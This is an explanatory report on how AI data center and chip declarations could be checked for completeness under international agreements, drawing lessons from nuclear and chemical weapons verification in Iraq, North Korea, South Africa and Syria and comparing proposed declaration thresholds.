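# Declarations of AI data centers and the problem of undeclared facilities

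## What does a data center declaration say, and when is it complete?

A data center declaration is a company's or state's formal statement of which data centers it runs and which AI chips they contain. AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would make such declarations compulsory, much as states already declare nuclear material and chemical plants under arms control treaties. The proposals start from chips because chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips take up space, draw power and come from very few factories. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

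Suppose an operator declares one site with 100,000 AI chips but leaves out a second site with 30,000. Inspectors visit the declared site and count all 100,000 chips. They have confirmed what the declaration says, but they will still underestimate what the operator can do because they don't know about the second site.

A declaration is correct if everything it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the operator had to declare. The one above is correct but incomplete. A declaration can also be both correct and complete and still describe a violation. For example, an operator could list every chip and report honestly what each one did, and so disclose a training run that the agreement forbids. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, treat that as a separate problem. In their scheme, companies would declare which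 large sets of chips they own and what they use them for, so an incomplete declaration might omit chips or some of the work done on listed chips. Missing chips look like the harder case. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for them to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power.

A verifier (the state, agency or auditor that checks the declaration) can catch false entries by sending inspectors to check the address and number that each entry gives. The inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the listed chips were absent, a random sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one absent chip about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95^60, or roughly 0.05. But no sample from the list, however large, will include the 30,000 chips at the other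 site, because they are not on the list. To find those chips, the inspectors need information that comes from a source independent of the list and conflicts with it, such as a chipmaker's sales records or a satellite picture.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, built its system around accounts for each declared facility. Richard Hooper, who managed a reform of that system in the 1990s, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) that inspectors drew their conclusions location by location and, until 1991, tacitly assumed that a state's first declaration was complete. According to Hooper, judging completeness means evaluating the state as a whole, and it can require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide. A state with something to hide has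 the least reason to volunteer that access.

Hooper also describes the roughly 120 states that had, or would soon have, agreements meant for countries with almost no nuclear material. For these states, correctness and completeness are the same, because the only claim to check is that there is nothing to declare. Most countries would probably file similarly empty declarations for large AI data centers, and inspecting declared sites would not help verify them.

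Whether a declaration is complete also depends on what the rules require the declaring party to list. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an undeclared facility as one that a state was required to notify the agency about but did not, including plants that are closed or still under construction. If the same definition applied to AI, leaving out a half-built data center with no chips could make a declaration incomplete, but leaving out a small university cluster below the declaration threshold (the size at which a facility must be declared) would not.

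### Chips, clusters and megawatts

A chip count alone is not very informative, since some chips are much faster than others. The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a cluster is its FLOP per second. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. A data center is a building that may hold several clusters.

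Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training, and it has become the yardstick. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. If the 100,000 declared chips in the example are H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, then in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

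The 30,000 undeclared chips would need 300 days to reach the same total. An agreement can limit speed, in FLOP per second, or total computation, in FLOP. A limit on speed applies to a big cluster whatever it is doing, while a limit on the total also applies to a modest cluster that runs for a long time.

A data center's power draw gives a rough idea of its physical size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip, so the declared site would draw about 100 MW and the undeclared one about 30 MW. This rule of thumb applies only to H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 10 MW can power more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a hidden site of a given capacity gets smaller with each generation.

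### What attestation covers

Some of the checking could happen inside the chips through attestation, in which a chip cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. Attestation relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on a private key inside the chip that the owner cannot read or overwrite. A chip with both can sign certificates of its work, for instance that it produced a certain model from certain code and data. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which the owner could not delete a certificate undetected, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Even if they were, the verifier would know what every enrolled chip had done but nothing about chips that had never been enrolled.

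A developer might claim to have trained a model only on the enrolled chips. The certificates can establish that these chips performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the model, but they cannot rule out that chips at another site generated some of the training data, ran the trial experiments used to choose the developer's settings, or trained a copy of the finished model further. To verify that no other chips were used, the verifier needs evidence from outside the attested cluster, the same evidence it would need to show that the declaration is complete.

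*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also notes that if nobody knows where the chips are, their owner can simply decline to install the new firmware.

Manufacturers could in principle get around this by building chips that slow down or stop unless they receive regular permission to run. A hidden cluster of such chips would soon be useless. Baker and colleagues list this as one way to deal with undeclared clusters, but it requires tamper-proof hardware, which they regard as a major unsolved problem. It also does nothing about ordinary chips already in use, which someone would still have to find.

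### Where undeclared chips could be

The most obvious place for undeclared compute is a separate hidden site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such facilities "dark compute" and examines whether a state could put one on the seabed. A state might also build underground, or inside something that looks like a factory. Besides the cost of construction, exotic sites bring a risk of exposure. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with underwater data centers, and that hiring one of them means more people know about the site.

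Undeclared chips could also sit inside a declared site, such as in a hall that the declaration describes as storage. The building, its power lines and its cooling plant would already have an innocent explanation. Another 10,000 H100s at the example site would raise its power draw only from about 100 MW to 110 MW. But inspectors would already be visiting the site. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their declared designs, partly to rule out hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same with data centers.

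An owner could also spread the chips over many clusters, each below the declaration threshold. It is less clear that this breaks a rule. If an agreement counts chips site by site and sets the threshold at 1,000, an owner with 100 clusters of 900 chips has 90,000 chips and nothing to declare. Baker and colleagues close that loophole by counting all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are.

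Training one model on chips scattered across many sites is hard because the chips have to exchange so much data. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the largest decentralized training run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Baker and colleagues are more worried, and describe decentralized training as increasingly successful. Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites because separate copies can work with little contact, so small clusters might matter for deployment well before they matter for training.

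An evader can also combine these options. Suppose that 10,000 hidden chips are enough for a violation, and that the verifier can reliably detect 10,000 in a declared building or 10,000 elsewhere. An operator who hides 6,000 in each place could escape both checks with 12,000 in total. Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that matters overall, so that whatever escapes both checks adds up to less than the limit. In this example, each check would then have to reliably detect 5,000 chips, which is harder than detecting 10,000.

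### Withheld and diverted chips

Withheld chips are those that existed when the agreement started but that their owner left out of the first declaration. Diverted chips disappear later, after tracking has begun. For example, a shipment might vanish on the way to a customer, or an operator might report chips as scrapped and move them to another building.

Diversion leaves a gap in the records, because a factory shipped a chip that no declared data center has. The IAEA glossary counts the removal of nuclear material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, and under a similar rule for chips, the verifier would not have to prove what the missing ones were used for. Withheld chips are harder to trace because nobody kept such records when the owner bought them, so the verifier has to reconstruct years of sales and resales. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if new chips were tracked perfectly,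 the search for hidden ones would have to succeed only once, at the start.

One might hope that withheld chips would stop mattering as new production dwarfs the old stock. Scher and colleagues disagree, on the grounds that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This seems right. The 30,000 undeclared H100s in the example can perform about 10^26 FLOP every 90 days whether they make up 1% of the world's stock or 0.1%. They might even gain in value for a while. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, the same chips could do what would have taken nine times as many at the outset, less whatever had broken down in the meantime. (Their treaty would restrict AI research partly to stop this trend.)

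Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change as governments came to understand the stakes. Negotiations could also prompt states to create such facilities, since a state that expects to declare its chips in two years could hide some of them before then.

### Who declares to whom

The simplest arrangement is for a company to declare to its own government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a model in which developers would notify their government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable system, and firms that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, goes further. Under its "Plan A", as Scott Alexander summarizes it in Astral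 Codex Ten, chip factories, their customers and data centers would all register with the government and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this to US regulation of the manufacture and sale of Xanax. The comparison works well for companies, because a government can demand a company's tax and customs records, search its premises and prosecute its managers.

It works less well between rival states, because the government with the power to search may be the one hiding the chips. Plan A aims for the United States and China each to know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. Scher and colleagues think voluntary submission would not be enough, because they expect each country to assume that the other is holding chips back. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for direct checking when they inspected each other's weapons. Preparations for AI are at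 an early stage. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures.

States could instead declare to an international agency, as they do with nuclear material. That would suit the many countries without much of an intelligence service. But an agency has only the access its agreements provide, and it relies on others for leads. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

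These arrangements would probably be layered, with companies declaring to governments and governments passing the figures on. A company's omission would then carry over into the state's declaration even if the government had acted in good faith, and a verifier that discovered the missing site would have to work out who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government should normally detect a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. That inference is reasonable for a 100 MW site, but a government may not know about a few thousand chips in a rented warehouse.

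## How have gaps in nuclear and chemical declarations been found?

States have filed declarations of their nuclear material with the IAEA for about half a century. Since 1997 they have also declared chemical weapons and chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Several governments left things out of their declarations. Inspectors discovered North Korea's omissions within months, largely by testing samples from a plant it had declared. Iraq's omissions became known only after it lost a war, and the bombs and rockets missing from Syria's declaration became known only after its government fell. In South Africa, inspectors instead had to show that a cooperative government had left nothing out.

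### Nuclear accounts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognized nuclear powers must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The IAEA's model text for these comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, requires the state to list all the material that safeguards cover in an initial report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state must also describe each facility, including its location, capacity and layout, how material moves through it, and how the operator tracks that material. For a new plant, the description is due before any nuclear material arrives.

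From then on the system works like bookkeeping. The IAEA divides facilities into zones called material balance areas, where it is possible to measure everything that enters or leaves. The state reports every change, and from time to time the operator measures what is actually there. The key figure is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (last measured stock + receipts − shipments) − stock measured now.

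If a fuel plant began with 500 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If the operator can find only 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The cause might be theft or just imprecise measurement, so the IAEA states a margin of error along with the figure.

These accounts can show that material has left a declared plant, but not that a secret plant is running on unreported uranium. INFCIRC/153 exempts mining and ore processing from safeguards, so a state with its own mine could supply a secret plant without causing a shortfall in any account.

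The rules on access had the same weakness, because the state's own list largely determined where inspectors could go. On routine inspections, they had access only to the records and to "strategic points", which are agreed places inside declared facilities. To check an initial report, they could go wherever the report, or an inspection based on it, indicated that there was nuclear material. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but only after consulting the state.

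### Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and had declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited regularly and found nothing seriously wrong. But Iraq had not declared a large programme to enrich uranium for weapons, mainly with electromagnetic separators called calutrons, a technique from the 1940s that most Western analysts considered obsolete. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

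After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear activities and let the IAEA inspect any site. Iraq's first declarations omitted its enrichment programme. A defector then described the programme, and satellite pictures showed Iraqi crews moving large disc-shaped objects between sites. In late June 1991, inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. In September, inspectors seized documents describing work on a bomb design.

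*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that the shock led governments to strengthen the system considerably. More frequent or more precise measurements of the declared fuel would not have revealed the calutrons.

### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country filed its initial report in May. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single test in 1990. IAEA inspectors took swipe and waste samples at the declared reprocessing plant in Yongbyon.

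Plutonium carries a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero each time someone separates plutonium. After t years,

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, its samples should all have been about the same age, but they pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium North Korea had presented, which suggested there was more plutonium somewhere.

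The samples could not show whether the additional amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two sites that probably held reprocessing waste, judging by satellite pictures. North Korea refused, announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and later built nuclear weapons.

This case is the most encouraging one for detection, but it is much less encouraging about what happens after a gap is found. The IAEA found the gap quickly, mostly by using ordinary inspection rights. Inspectors who visited a declared site found evidence of something undeclared because the same process had left traces in both the product and the waste.

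### South Africa

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and soon gave the IAEA an inventory that included highly enriched uranium. It did not disclose that much of this uranium came from nuclear weapons it had built and dismantled. President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that there had been six. South Africa's safeguards agreement covered the material it held when the agreement took effect, so the inventory could have been complete without mentioning the weapons. But the secret weapons program raised the possibility that South Africa had also withheld some uranium.

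To check, inspectors used daily operating records from the country's pilot enrichment plant to work out what it could have produced between the late 1970s and 1990. They relied on the fact that enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the feed must equal the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the depleted uranium left behind.

This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If a plant has left 300 tonnes of depleted uranium and the measured share of uranium-235 in it is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the estimate is off by 30 kg of uranium-235. That is more than the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The inspectors found an apparent discrepancy at first, but after further work the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have made.

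A finding of "consistent with" is weaker than a finding of "complete", but it may be the best that anyone can do for past production. Inspectors also needed an unusual amount of help from South Africa, which had kept detailed records, opened them to the inspectors and let its former weapons staff answer questions. Verifiers looking for withheld AI chips would probably not get this much help.

### The Additional Protocol

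The IAEA learned from Iraq and North Korea that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. It could do some of this under existing agreements but needed new legal powers for the rest. In May 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which states can add to their safeguards agreements.

The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), extends the declaration from nuclear material to most of what a country needs to produce and process it. States must report uranium mines, factories that make sensitive equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and their nuclear plans for the next ten years. For each nuclear site, they must supply a map and describe every building, including its contents if these are not obvious from its use. The first version is due within 180 days, and updates are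 due every May.

This rule would have required Iraq to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq could have lied, but a false description is easier to catch than an omission, because inspectors can walk into the building and compare it with the description. The wider declaration therefore turns some questions about whether a declaration is complete into questions about whether it is correct. An AI agreement could likewise require a description of every building on a data center campus.

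The protocol also lets the IAEA cross-check trade. Exporting states report shipments of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, with quantities and destinations, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. A buyer can then hide a purchase only if the seller also lies or is outside the reporting system.

Inspectors also gain what the protocol calls complementary access. They can pick any place on a nuclear site to make sure nothing undeclared is there, and visit other declared locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. They may not use this access "mechanistically or systematically" to verify everything in the wider declaration. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The host can request managed access, meaning rules that protect its secrets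 but still let the inspectors do their job.

The new powers are narrower away from declared locations. The IAEA can name any location in the country, but only to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring location or some other means instead. Inspectors can look around only if the samples do not resolve the question. This sequence makes sense for uranium, which leaves particles on floors and walls. It would be nearly useless for AI chips, because swipe samples cannot show that a warehouse contains a cluster. An AI version of the protocol would need to let inspectors look inside from the start.

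Baker finds no known major failure in the IAEA's system where the Additional Protocol applies, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is good, but it rests on few cases. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems for each kind of nuclear treaty, and a facility that nobody has found would not be counted as a failure. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government that plans to cheat has a reason not to adopt it. According to the IAEA, 141 states had an Additional Protocol in force in March 2023.

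### Chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also covers the large civilian industry that uses some of the same ingredients. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) describes a set of declarations for each. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, along with a plan for destroying both. For some items, the declaration must go back to 1 January 1946. The state must also make its first industry declarations within those 30 days and then update them every year.

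The industrial declarations depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how much of it a plant handles. The convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, Schedule 2 contains less common ingredients, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

| Chemicals | Level at which a plant site must be declared | What the declaration covers |
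|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any facility allowed to produce them | Exact location, detailed technical description, past and planned activity |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Owner, location, capacity, quantities, activities and sales |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes a year | Name, location and main activities |
| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes a year in total, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Name, location, main activities and approximate output |

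States also report their total imports and exports of scheduled chemicals by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's exports with another's imports. Tanzman and Kellman warn that this works only if most states file on time and accurately. If many declarations are late or sloppy, a mismatch that points to a real violation is hard to tell from the harmless ones, and the same could happen with chip records.

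Whether a plant is subject to inspection depends on the quantities of chemicals involved. In the United States, for example, the inspection threshold for plants that make other organic chemicals is 200 tonnes a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page, inspectors check that the declaration is accurate, that the activity is commercial, that nobody has diverted scheduled chemicals and that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. A routine visit therefore partly tests whether a declaration is complete, but only at a plant that has already been declared.

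### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries destroyed the chemicals shipped out in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. This would have ended the programme if the declaration had been complete.

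Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. From 2014 on, OPCW staff compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and compiled a list of 26 unresolved issues. By May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that nobody has verified, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

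Further chemical attacks provided more evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in March 2017, almost three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in the March 2017 attacks. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of its membership rights. The OPCW still couldn't find what was missing, although it had strong grounds by then to consider the declaration incomplete.

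That changed after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites, and since March 2025 they have gone to more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. In August 2025 they sampled decaying buried barrels, which turned out to contain a chemical warfare agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* also highlighted evidence of nerve agent at a previously undeclared site. In early 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents, three of which together held more than 7,500 pages.

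In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites. The weapons included the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame.

OPCW teams verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). This was the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In late November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, Shatta (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*.

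In May 2026, the OPCW still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. Syria originally declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved. Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after the OPCW had learned of them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

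In Iraq, Syria and South Africa, inspectors got the access they needed because of a military defeat, a change of government or a voluntary decision to disarm. None of these happened in North Korea, and inspectors never saw the suspected waste sites. An AI agreement between powerful states would have to work without any of these events, so these cases support it less than the eventual discoveries might suggest.

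### How other treaties arranged inspections

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked more broadly in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay from a research sprint in April 2026. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a new organization that the treaty creates, or an existing organization. They also compared bilateral treaties with multilateral ones and looked at features such as remote monitoring. The essay does not explain how the coders handled borderline cases.

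Bilateral treaties rely on the parties to inspect each other in 95% of cases and use institutional inspectors in only 4.9%. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times as often, probably because mutual inspection is harder to coordinate among a hundred states than between two. The exact ratio is unreliable, though, because it may depend on just three bilateral cases. The percentages would fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones.

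The researchers also looked at national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other ways of collecting information remotely. All ten clauses that forbid interference with them are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. Such clauses would therefore be new in a multilateral AI treaty. They would also be useful, because a state that can legally hide its data centers from satellites can defeat one of the few checks that do not depend on its declaration.

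Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other. The IAEA, for instance, uses cameras and seals to monitor declared facilities between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with inspections as a backup.

The data support this only in part, because they describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't measure whether inspectors found what states had hidden. Cameras at declared plants would not have helped in Iraq. The proposed monitoring of power grids and exports might help more because it could also detect undeclared sites, but it has less precedent.

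### Does the comparison hold for AI chips?

The biggest difference is that nuclear and chemical programs leave physical traces, while AI chips leave nothing comparable. Tests on plutonium in North Korea could show when it had been separated, and barrels in Syria still contained identifiable chemicals after years underground. If an operator empties an undeclared data center before inspectors arrive, the inspectors may find power lines and cooling equipment, but no residue from which to work out how many chips were there or what they computed. They would need other evidence, such as purchase records, electricity bills or accounts from people who worked there.

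Chips, however, are much easier to count than nuclear material. The IAEA has to allow for measurement error whenever it weighs uranium or estimates what an old enrichment plant produced. Chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers, so measurement error could not explain a shortfall of 5,000 chips. There are also few places where someone could make advanced chips secretly, whereas Iraq could build its own calutrons. Chip accounts could therefore be more exact than nuclear accounts have been, if someone starts keeping them early enough.

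Moving chips is fairly easy. The servers for 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, which a few dozen trucks could carry. Iraq tried to evade inspectors by driving calutron parts around, and a chip owner could do the same with less risk of leaving traces. But to use the chips after moving them, the operator needs another building with enough power and cooling ready, which is harder to hide than the trucks.

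Private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business, so the chemical convention is probably a better model than nuclear safeguards. It already covers thousands of commercial plants, sets thresholds by quantity and requires more detail where the danger is greater. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This is a serious problem for rules about how chips may be used, but it matters less for checking that declarations are complete. If owners must declare every large cluster, an undeclared one breaks the rule whatever it is running, so inspectors only need to establish that it exists.

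Suspicion is harder to justify for chips because they have everyday uses. Enriched uranium in an undeclared building is alarming in itself, but a shipment of servers to a warehouse is normal commerce, and verifiers would have to sort through many innocent shipments. They might also have trouble hiring people with the skills to do this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

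Baker is fairly optimistic that governments could agree to reveal where their data centers are, though they might object. Nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to expand quickly.

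The expansion was slow. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the approval of the Additional Protocol, which then had to enter into force one state at a time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. A big cluster can finish a large training run within months. If an AI agreement put off dealing with undeclared sites, as the early nuclear system did, a hidden cluster could complete such a run long before anyone agreed on the powers to look for it.

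## What would AI operators have to declare, and above what size?

The chemical convention specifies which chemicals plant owners must report and from what quantity. An AI agreement would likewise need to specify what operators must declare about each site and the size at which that duty begins. The proposals differ most on size. Thresholds in the proposals and in rules that governments have already tried range from 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to 100,000 (about $3 billion at the same price).

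### The contents of a declaration

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed list of what to declare. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give an international technical body a register of its clusters above the threshold. The register would state each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how the chips are connected and, where available, their serial numbers.

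States would update the register at least every 90 days. But Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach their proposed limit on training runs in 12 days, so the draft also requires states to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. This would make it harder for an operator to report chips as scrapped and then use them elsewhere.

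Baker and colleagues want companies to declare how they use their chips, in addition to listing them. The declaration of use would include trained models, data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so companies would submit it through technology that lets a verifier run tests without seeing the contents. The list of buildings and chips, which has to be complete first, is less sensitive because competitors can do little with it.

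Both owners and users of large clusters would have to file declarations. If a cloud customer reported work on 20,000 chips at a site missing from the cloud company's list, the mismatch would reveal the site. This check would fail if the two colluded.

An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), describes what inspectors would do. They would compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, check the data center's total computing power, make sure that it used only approved chip models, and read activity logs stored by the chips. For these checks, the declaration would have to include the chips' serial numbers and models and the data center's total computing power.

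The register in the treaty draft has no entry for the owner, the power supply or the building's design. Baker and colleagues would include the owner, and their proposal to compare data centers with declared designs would require floor plans. The European Union's reporting rules for data centers, which are meant to save energy, already cover power. The table below combines these fields into a declaration for an imaginary 100 MW site. Some of the site's chips are Nvidia GB200s, a newer model about 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

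| Field | Entry for the imaginary site | Who would require it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Street address and coordinates | Scher and colleagues; EU energy rules |
| Owner and operator | Example Compute Ltd, a subsidiary of Example Holdings | Baker and colleagues; EU energy rules |
| Chip models and counts | 64,000 H100s in 8,000 servers; 18,000 GB200s in 250 racks | Scher and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
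| Serial numbers | Attached list of all 82,000 | Scher and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues |
| Total capacity | 109,000 H100-equivalents | Wasil and colleagues |
| Networking | One cluster in each of two halls; 400 Gbit/s per chip within a hall | Scher and colleagues |
| Power | 100 MW for computing equipment | EU energy rules |
| Building design | Two data halls and one storage hall; floor plans attached | Baker and colleagues |
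| Users | Owner, 70% of capacity; two customers, 15% each | Baker and colleagues |
| Transfers | 800 H100s to another declared site on 3 March; notice given on 12 February | Scher and colleagues |
| Retirements | 240 broken H100s in storage, still in the count; 60 destroyed, certificates attached | Scher and colleagues |

The entries can be checked against one another. The H100s draw about 1 kW each, or 64 MW in total, and the GB200 racks draw about 130 kW each, or 32.5 MW in total. Together they use 96.5 MW, which leaves 3.5 MW for storage, networking and everything else. To hide another 10,000 H100s in the same building, an operator would also have to understate the power supply, and the electricity company knows the real figure. Power is easy to report and hard to fake, so it probably belongs in any AI declaration.

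Scher and colleagues also sketch a lighter arrangement for an early stage of cooperation, before any binding limits. Once a year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers. Each side could compare the other's list with its own satellite images but could not use it to account for individual chips.

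### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found a numerical limit on cluster size in three of them: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* each set two limits. Operators would need a license for a cluster above the lower limit and could not run one above the upper limit.

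The next table converts these limits, assuming that each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second and uses 1 kW. For comparison, it includes Baker and colleagues' looser definition and two government reporting rules, the EU's energy reporting and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Rule | What applies above the threshold | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Approximate power |
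|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Declaration and monitoring | 16 H100s, by speed or memory | 16 | 0.016 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues, lower limit | License | 10^17 FLOP per second | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| EU energy reporting | Yearly report | 500 kW of computing equipment | 500 | 0.5 MW |
| Aguirre, lower limit | License | 10^18 FLOP per second | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| Baker and colleagues | Declaration | "Thousands" of high-end AI chips | Thousands | Several MW |
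| Miotti and colleagues, upper limit | Ban | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| Aguirre, upper limit | Ban | 10^20 FLOP per second | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report to the US government | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 100 MW |

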